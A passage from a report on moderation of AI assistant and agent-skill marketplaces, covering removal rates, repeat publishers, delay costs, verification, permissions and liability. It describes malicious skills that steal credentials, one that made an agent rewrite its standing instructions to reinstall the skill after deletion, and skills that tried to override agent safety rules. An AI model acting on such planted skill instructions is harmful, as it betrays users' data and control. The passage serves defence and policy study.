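Even removing a skill by hand may fail. Zenity Labs found one that directed the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Zenity advises users to replace every password and key the agent could reach unless they can rule out that the password-stealing program ran.

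### How much marketplaces remove

Several studies recorded what happened to listings after researchers had found or reported them:

| Source | Listings | What happened | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1,804 GPTs reported to OpenAI | 1,316 removed within two weeks | Months, in many cases |
| Liu and colleagues | 157 malicious skills reported to two registries | All eventually removed | Up to three months undetected |
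| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 malicious skills from ClawHub's history | 8 still available at publication | Not stated |
| Hou and colleagues | 786,036 assistants in six stores | 5,462 disappeared, 132 probably for policy violations | Not stated |
| Zenity Labs | One family of copied skills | Removed within 12 hours of the report | About three weeks after turning harmful |

On September 11, 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI their list of GPTs that openly offered prohibited help. By September 25, 73% of the GPTs were gone, and others disappeared gradually over the following weeks. The researchers checked each GPT's status only every two weeks and could not see who had removed it, so some developers may have withdrawn their own. But removals had been steady before the report and rose sharply just after it, so OpenAI very likely acted on the list. OpenAI had left many of these GPTs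 available for months before the report.

The 488 GPTs that remained after two weeks may have stayed up because OpenAI had not reached them yet or because it disagreed that they broke its rules. Shen and colleagues' two reviewers had themselves disagreed about roughly one in seven of the GPTs they examined at the last stage.

The registries eventually removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, including 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, since the registries had access to records that outsiders lacked. The confirmation is fairly weak, because a registry loses almost nothing by dropping an obscure skill that security researchers call malicious. The registries may also have only stopped listing some of the skills. Both mainly index files stored on GitHub, so the files could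 have stayed there.

Three months is about the longest any of these skills could have been available, not an average, because Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 and the researchers collected theirs in January 2026. Liu and colleagues conclude that the registries were responsive but removal alone was not enough, because until the malicious skills were removed, users could not tell them from honest ones.

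The 89% figure from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is not the rate at which ClawHub removed skills in response to their reports, because they searched a historical copy of the marketplace that included skills already gone. The eight skills still available came from four accounts. Two of the eight were less clear-cut than the rest. Both tried to override the agent's safety rules and inserted hidden characters into its messages, but the researchers saw no other harmful action.

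Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring what stores remove without outside help. They found 132 probable policy removals, only about 1 in 6,000 of the assistants they collected. One was a GPT that had broken OpenAI's rules by giving medical advice. The researchers had to infer why assistants were removed, so the true number could be quite different. Still, one list from Shen and colleagues seems to have led to about ten times as many removals in two weeks as Hou and colleagues identified across six stores in five months.

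Marketplaces seem to act on most of the detailed reports researchers send them. Ordinary users may not get the same response, since they rarely submit a list of checked cases with evidence.

### Developers who return

A developer who loses a listing can publish another. Shen and colleagues compared when GPTs disappeared with when their developers created new ones, and found five developers who had recreated a prohibited GPT after losing the original. One of them created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" on May 31, 2024. It was gone by about July 31, and on August 3 the developer published "Vortex GPT", without the label that advertised its purpose.

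Only five of the 1,634 developers whose GPTs openly offered prohibited help were found to have published a replacement, which may mean that most of them gave up. But the method would have missed many of the others. It didn't count anyone who came back under a new account. Shen and colleagues could also recognise a replacement only if its listing still openly offered something prohibited, so they would have missed a developer who gave the new version an innocent name and description.

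The researchers also had little time to see whether removed developers returned. The largest wave of removals appeared in their data on September 25, and they last collected data on October 23. A developer who waited more than four weeks before trying again would not appear in the count.

The same thing happened faster on ClawHub. On February 2, 2026, a Snyk researcher found a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads that posed as ClawHub's official tool for managing skills. ClawHub removed it on February 3, but later that day another Snyk researcher found a renamed version from the same account, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. The renamed version was still available, with nearly 100 installations, when Snyk published its warning on February 4.

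The account could do this because ClawHub had removed the listing but still allowed the account to publish. Two of the eight malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues listed as still available on February 5 belonged to that account. The researchers also observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names and accounts, and linked more than 40 skills with a common pattern to a single party that produced them automatically. A marketplace that judges each listing separately will always have more to remove when attackers can produce skills that quickly.

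### What delay costs

A hypothetical example shows how the damage builds up. Suppose that people install a harmful skill 200 times a day and the marketplace removes it after 30 days. The number of installations is the daily rate multiplied by the delay:

200 × 30 = 6,000

On the day of removal, new installations through the marketplace stop, but the 6,000 existing ones remain. Delisting undoes none of them.

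The marketplace could have reduced the total by finding the skill sooner or by giving it less prominence, so that fewer people installed it each day. The table compares these two options. Its last column gives the total days installed, found by adding up how long each copy had been installed when the skill was removed, assuming nobody uninstalled it earlier.

| Scenario | Installations | Total days installed |
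|---|---|---|
| 200 a day, removed after 30 days | 6,000 | 90,000 |
| Half the delay: 200 a day for 15 days | 3,000 | 22,500 |
| Half the daily rate: 100 a day for 30 days | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| Both halved: 100 a day for 15 days | 1,500 | 11,250 |

Halving the delay prevents as many installations as halving the daily installation rate. The two are equally effective if the skill steals a password the first time it runs. If it copies the user's emails every day, halving the delay is better because each installed skill also runs for less time.

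The comparison also changes if the skill is becoming more popular. Suppose that daily installations rise steadily from zero to 400 over the 30 days. The total is again 6,000, but only 1,500 occur in the first 15 days. Halving the delay now prevents three-quarters of the installations, while halving the daily rate still prevents only half. A skill that climbs a leaderboard may follow this pattern, since each new installation makes it more visible. If most people install a skill in its first few days, perhaps because of an advertisement, cutting the delay from 30 days to 15 prevents far fewer installations.

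For a product that starts out clean, as the Paperclip copies did, the delay is counted from the harmful change. People who installed the clean version can also be exposed if they update it. If 2,000 of them had done so, the total would be 8,000.

These are counts of installations, so the number of people harmed could be much smaller. The example also assumes that the marketplace eventually finds the skill. If it never does, the skill keeps adding 200 installations a day.

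### The case for moderation after publication

Even a perfect reviewer would have passed the Paperclip copies on July 5, because only a check made after July 11 could have found the harmful setup guide. Any marketplace that allows updates or outside links therefore needs to keep checking what it has already approved.

Moderation after publication can also respond to abuses that nobody anticipated. When Koi scanned ClawHub again in mid-February 2026, about two weeks after its first report, it found around 25 new categories of malicious skill, including fake security scanners. Checks written on February 1 would have targeted different disguises. Once moderators know of an attack, they can search everything already published for the same server, account or wording.

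Moderators have better evidence after publication. A month of use can produce user complaints and download records that reviewers don't have beforehand, and a delayed attack may have happened by then.

Honest developers benefit as well, because they can publish without waiting. In the earlier example of a scanner with a 5% false-positive rate, holding every flagged skill for review would delay about 4,900 skills from honest developers, who could face the same wait with every update. The delay would also hurt users, particularly when an update fixed a security flaw.

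Moderation that relies on evidence from real use can act only after people have been exposed, and it misses abuses that users don't notice or don't want to report. This may be acceptable when the marketplace can stop the harm by removing the listing, as with a GPT that picks football bets or a description that promises too much. It is much harder to justify for a skill that can read every password on a computer, because removing the skill later doesn't undo the theft of any passwords it has already taken.

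## What marketplaces can do besides removing listings

Removing a listing comes too late to prevent some harm, so marketplaces also need measures that work earlier or limit the damage. They can verify developers, act against whole accounts, restrict what a product can access, limit each approval to one version, and show users where their data goes. OpenAI does all of this to some degree in its plugin directory, which now includes connected apps. OpenClaw began 2026 with very few rules for ClawHub and has added many since.

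### Verifying developers

Anyone who submits a plugin to OpenAI must verify their identity as an individual or a business, and the directory displays the verified name. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, reviewers reject plugins submitted under an unverified name. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also ban impersonation and copycat designs and require contact details for customer support.

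These rules would have obstructed the developer who imitated 85 brands on two skill registries. They would have had to pass as 85 businesses or publish 85 brands' tools under one verified name, which a reviewer would probably have noticed. Li and colleagues write that no marketplace requires a verified identity to publish skills, but OpenAI's current rules require one for skills in its directory.

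ClawHub protects names instead of checking identities. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, only someone with access to an organisation's ClawHub account can publish a plugin under that organisation's name. Developers also can't label their skills "official", "trusted" or "verified". If a stranger has already registered a company's name, the company must file a claim with public proof that it owns the name.

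The main benefit of verifying developers' identities is that a banned developer needs more than a new email address to return. Verification does not reveal what a developer intends, and a determined criminal can still use someone else's identity, for example by paying someone to register or by using a stolen credential, as the TrojanPony attacker did. The verified name would then make users more likely to trust the malicious listing.

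Much of the burden of identity verification falls on honest developers. OpenAI lets them publish under their own name or a verified business name and describes no option for a pseudonym. Someone who builds a tool for reporting police abuse may have good reason to use a pseudonym. A marketplace could verify developers privately and display their pseudonyms, but it would then hold records that hackers could steal or a government could demand. It could also require verification only for products that need sensitive access, so that an anonymous developer could still publish a recipe assistant.

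### Acting on accounts instead of single listings

A few accounts published most of the confirmed malicious skills. Two accounts published 81% of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, and a single account published 78% of the 247 skills aimed at cryptocurrency theft. The brand imitator published more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed elsewhere. Moderators who had recognised one of that developer's 85 skills as malicious could have dealt with all of them by suspending the account.

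Account bans would have achieved much less on the GPT Store, where most developers who openly offered prohibited help had only one such GPT. Banning every developer with more than one would have removed 26% of these GPTs. The figures for skills may also exaggerate the benefit of bans, because Guo and colleagues searched for more skills from accounts that security companies had already exposed.

OpenClaw has made it harder to abuse ClawHub in this way, as a comparison of its rules shows:

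| | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old | Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough, with no age stated |
| Smallest possible skill | One instruction file | One instruction file |
| Review before release | Not compulsory | Automated checks on every version |
| User reports | Reports from more than three people hid a skill automatically | Moderators can hide reported skills, with no automatic threshold stated |
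| Repeated abuse | Moderators could ban users | Daily checks of publishers, with warnings and possible automatic penalties |

The older rules on accounts and reports come from an earlier version of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, and the current age rule comes from its replacement, which has the same title. *Clawhub Publish Howto*, a guide written by a user, quotes an error message requiring an account at least 14 days old. Even if that figure is current, an age limit mainly stops people who haven't planned ahead, because an attacker can register ten accounts today and use them all in two weeks.

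OpenClaw can now hide all of a publisher's existing listings from search or make new ones start out hidden. Its software also scans daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who reaches the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning with a deadline, and OpenClaw may ban them automatically if the next scan after the deadline gives the same result. Because warnings help careless developers but also give thieves more time, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* does not guarantee one in cases of obvious abuse.

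Mistakes are more serious when a marketplace acts on accounts, because one wrong decision can take down a developer's entire work. Suppose that a scanner wrongly flags 5% of honest skills and a developer has published 40 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the scanner flags at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A marketplace that suspended accounts after a single flag would suspend most of its productive honest developers. OpenClaw accepts large catalogues if the skills are distinct, maintained and used, and it treats a warning sign as a reason for review, not as proof. A confirmed malicious skill would be a much safer basis for suspension than a scanner's label.

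Moderators also have to ban an attacker's other accounts, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observed attackers using them to republish their skills. OpenClaw forbids people to rotate accounts to avoid a ban, but moderators have to recognise the new accounts to enforce this. They can look for accounts whose skills send data to the same server or share unusual text. Moving to a new server takes an attacker more work than rewording a skill, which takes minutes. Moderators still need to check each match, because honest developers also share cloud services and copy each other's templates.

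### Limiting permissions

Permission limits can reduce harm without anyone having to judge a developer's intent. Li and colleagues express the consent gap in terms of two sets of actions. The set *A* contains everything an agent can do, and *D* contains what a skill's developer has declared it will do. An agent that follows the skill can take any action in *A*, so users are exposed to the difference between the sets:

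*A* \ *D* = actions the agent can take that the developer did not declare

The weather skill described earlier had a legitimate reason to contact a weather site and email the forecast, but no declared reason to read the user's keys or send them to an outsider. Software that confined the skill to its declared actions would have blocked the theft. It would also have blocked the same behaviour if the developer had added it by accident or someone else had taken over the project.

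Such limits work only if developers declare what their skills need and the agent's software enforces those declarations, and the shared standard for skills guarantees neither. Li and colleagues point out that a user who runs a skill in a sandbox still can't tell whether the restrictions are adequate, because the developer never had to state what the skill needs.

OpenAI has more control over connected apps because ChatGPT stands between the user and the developer's server. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for organisations, explains that an app receives only the information in each request and has no general access to ChatGPT's memories of the user. If the app displays its own buttons or forms in the chat, they run in a sandbox and can normally contact only addresses that the developer declared. OpenAI must approve any wider access and can withdraw it later.

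ChatGPT also asks users to confirm before an app changes or sends anything outside the chat, although a workspace administrator can choose looser settings. Developers label each of an app's tools as either read-only or able to change information. A false label could weaken this safeguard, and OpenAI lists inaccurate labels as a common reason for rejecting apps. OpenAI also bans general-purpose tools that hide many operations behind one name, so that reviewers can examine each operation.

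Organisations can set narrower limits, such as having an administrator allow an email tool to send messages only to company addresses. This might have stopped the malicious skill that bcc'd messages to an outsider, but only if the rule covered the bcc field. OpenAI's own example restricts only the "to" field.

Permission limits do not prevent harm that a product can do within its declared job. A backup tool has to read and upload private files, so its developer can misuse those files without exceeding any limit. A chatbot that pretends to be a therapist can give dangerous advice without access to files or accounts. An app that recommends banks needs permission only to fetch a list, even if its developer has filled the list with paid referrals.

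Limits also fail when a developer persuades the user to go around them. Users who followed ClawHavoc's false setup steps outside a sandbox gave the malware the same access to their computers that they had. A dangerous link on a listing opens in the user's browser, where ChatGPT's restrictions on the app don't apply.

Under strict limits, a legitimate tool stops working if its developer forgets to declare access it needs, and users who see frequent permission requests may start approving them without reading them. A marketplace can reduce these requests by blocking clearly unnecessary access, such as a weather skill's access to stored passwords, without asking the user.

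### Locking reviewed versions and rechecking changes

A marketplace can stop a developer from quietly replacing an approved product by tying approval to particular files. Its software calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. If a download's fingerprint differs from the approved one, the user's software can refuse to install it. Li and colleagues note that agent skills normally lack this protection, because users approve a skill in general rather than a specific version. The original approval therefore still applies after someone changes the skill.

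ClawHub now keeps each new version out of search and downloads until those exact files have passed automated checks. OpenClaw also compares fingerprints when users install plugins in its newer package format. On a marketplace with these rules, the attacker who copied Paperclip's skills would have had to submit the harmful setup guide as a new version, instead of changing the files behind existing listings.

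The checks would still have had to recognise the guide as harmful. OpenClaw refuses to publish a version if its checks find malicious content, keep failing or time out. Its listed reasons for refusal do not include the milder label "suspicious", which it uses for versions that need caution or review. This could leave a large gap, because *After the Party* found that ClawHub's AI scanner almost always chose "suspicious" over "malicious".

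Rechecking every change also takes a lot of work. Huang and colleagues recorded roughly 750,000 changes. If each had been a new version and a scanner had wrongly flagged 5% of them, reviewers would have received about 37,500 false alarms. A marketplace could focus on changes that add a script, an outside address or a new permission, but it would then have less protection against attacks that only reword the instructions.

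OpenAI requires a new review for changes to a plugin's skills or public description, but handles changes to a connected app's tools through a daily scan. It judges each tool separately by its definition, which states what the tool does and what information it accepts. For example, the developer of a note-taking app might add a tool for creating notes, delete one for archiving them, and change the search tool so that it also asks for a folder. The next scan removes the archiving tool at once. The tool for creating notes becomes available when it passes automated checks, and the old search definition stays in use until the new one passes.

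OpenAI's rules for such changes seem to have been stricter before. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, an undated forum thread started by jbrodriguez, someone advised the developer to submit a new version for review after a small change to one tool's description. Automated updates let honest developers fix mistakes faster, but changed tools can then reach users without a person looking at them first.

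Neither system locks the program on the developer's server. OpenAI acknowledges that changes to this program take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. OpenAI requires a new submission if the developer moves the app to a different web address, but someone who broke into the existing server would not need to move the app.

### Showing users what data goes where

Users depend on what a developer tells them when nobody outside the company can inspect its server. The privacy policy that users see before connecting an app must list the types of personal data collected, the purposes, the kinds of recipients, how long the developer keeps the data, and any choices users have.

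OpenAI also restricts what developers may collect. Plugins may not ask for passwords, government identity numbers, payment card data or protected health information. They may not request the full conversation or add fields "just in case" the information is useful. These rules address the fields for whole messages that Carrillo and colleagues found in many custom GPTs.

Requiring developers to publish a privacy policy is not enough. OpenAI required one for custom GPTs with actions, yet very few of the GPTs that could send personal data disclosed all of it. Reviewers of connected apps now compare the policy with what the app returns during testing, and OpenAI lists undisclosed user data among its common reasons for rejection. This comparison should catch many careless developers, but it can't reveal what a server keeps after a request or passes on to someone else.

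ClawHub's scanner checks for a similar mismatch. Developers should declare when a skill needs the key to a paid service, so that users can see this before installing it, and the scanner looks for keys that a skill uses but does not declare. Users can't tell from the declaration what happens to the key afterwards.

Showing users the developer's name helps them interpret the rest of a notice. "This app will send your income to Smith & Co." is more useful than a general warning about third parties. OpenAI requires apps with their own interface in the chat to identify their developers clearly, so that users don't mistake a developer's form for OpenAI's. But even an accurate notice leaves the decision to users, who may not read it or know whether Smith & Co. is trustworthy. Honest developers also have to rewrite their policies whenever their apps collect something new.

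### What is known about OpenAI's results

OpenAI's documents describe procedures but don't include figures on how many plugins reviewers reject, how many harmful ones they miss, or how long removal takes. The large outside studies by Shen, Hou, Rodriguez and their colleagues cover custom GPTs, so they can't show whether the rules for connected apps work. Researchers could use today's directory to repeat Carrillo and colleagues' comparison of privacy policies with requested data.

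OpenAI makes two other choices that probably limit the damage from a bad plugin. An approved plugin does not appear on the directory's main pages unless OpenAI selects it, and developers can't ask for this. Most users will find a new plugin only through a direct link or by searching for its name, so it should grow more slowly. OpenAI can also disable a connected app immediately for everyone, because each request passes through ChatGPT. ClawHub can't disable a skill already on someone's computer.

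Organisations can also add custom apps that were never reviewed for the public directory. OpenAI does not vet these, although it blocks known malicious websites and monitors requests. It advises organisations to connect only to servers they know and trust.

### Who is responsible for a deceptive listing

The developer is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Stealing passwords is a crime in most countries, whether the thief uses an email or an agent skill. According to VentureBeat's summary of OpenAI's rules when the app directory opened, developers are responsible for how their apps handle data once they receive it. But a victim first has to find the developer, and researchers traced ClawHavoc to accounts but not to named people.

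In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally protects a company from liability for illegal material that others store on its service if the company does not know about the material and acts quickly once it finds out. Under consumer law, a marketplace can lose this protection if it presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe the marketplace itself supplied it. Marketplaces therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to show who made each listing.

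The Act also requires some marketplaces to identify traders before letting them offer products or services to EU consumers. The marketplace must collect information including the trader's name, contact details and proof of identity, make reasonable efforts to check it, and show users the name and contact details. These duties apply only to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders remotely, and they generally exempt platforms run by small companies.

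A trader acts for business or professional purposes, so a hobbyist who shares a free skill is not one, and the duties do not apply to many of the listings on a skill registry. The publisher of a free skill can still be a trader, such as an accountancy firm that offers a free tax helper to attract clients. Since 2022, EU consumer law has also covered some free digital services if the supplier uses people's personal data for more than providing the service.

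It is less clear whether installing a free assistant creates the kind of contract the Act covers, and whether that contract is made on the marketplace. OpenAI currently tells developers to send buyers to their own websites to pay, so it could argue that users make their contracts there. A site such as skills.sh, which links to files on GitHub, could argue that it only helps people find those files. Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to AI marketplaces.

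The US has a narrower identification law, the INFORM Consumers Act, which makes online marketplaces verify high-volume sellers of physical consumer goods but doesn't cover software. American authorities rely mainly on general laws against deception. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against DoNotPay, a developer rather than a marketplace, for advertising an AI "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000.

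The FTC has been less consistent about tools that help customers deceive other people. In 2024 it also acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The reversal makes it unclear how the agency would treat a developer whose assistant openly writes spam or disguises AI-generated essays.

Pennsylvania is trying to hold a marketplace responsible by suing Character Technologies. It is unsettled how far Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act applies in such cases. This federal law generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It probably protects a marketplace best when a developer writes "licensed therapist" in a tagline. The marketplace's case for protection is weaker when its own AI model generates a false licence number, or when its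 software generates the tagline for the developer.
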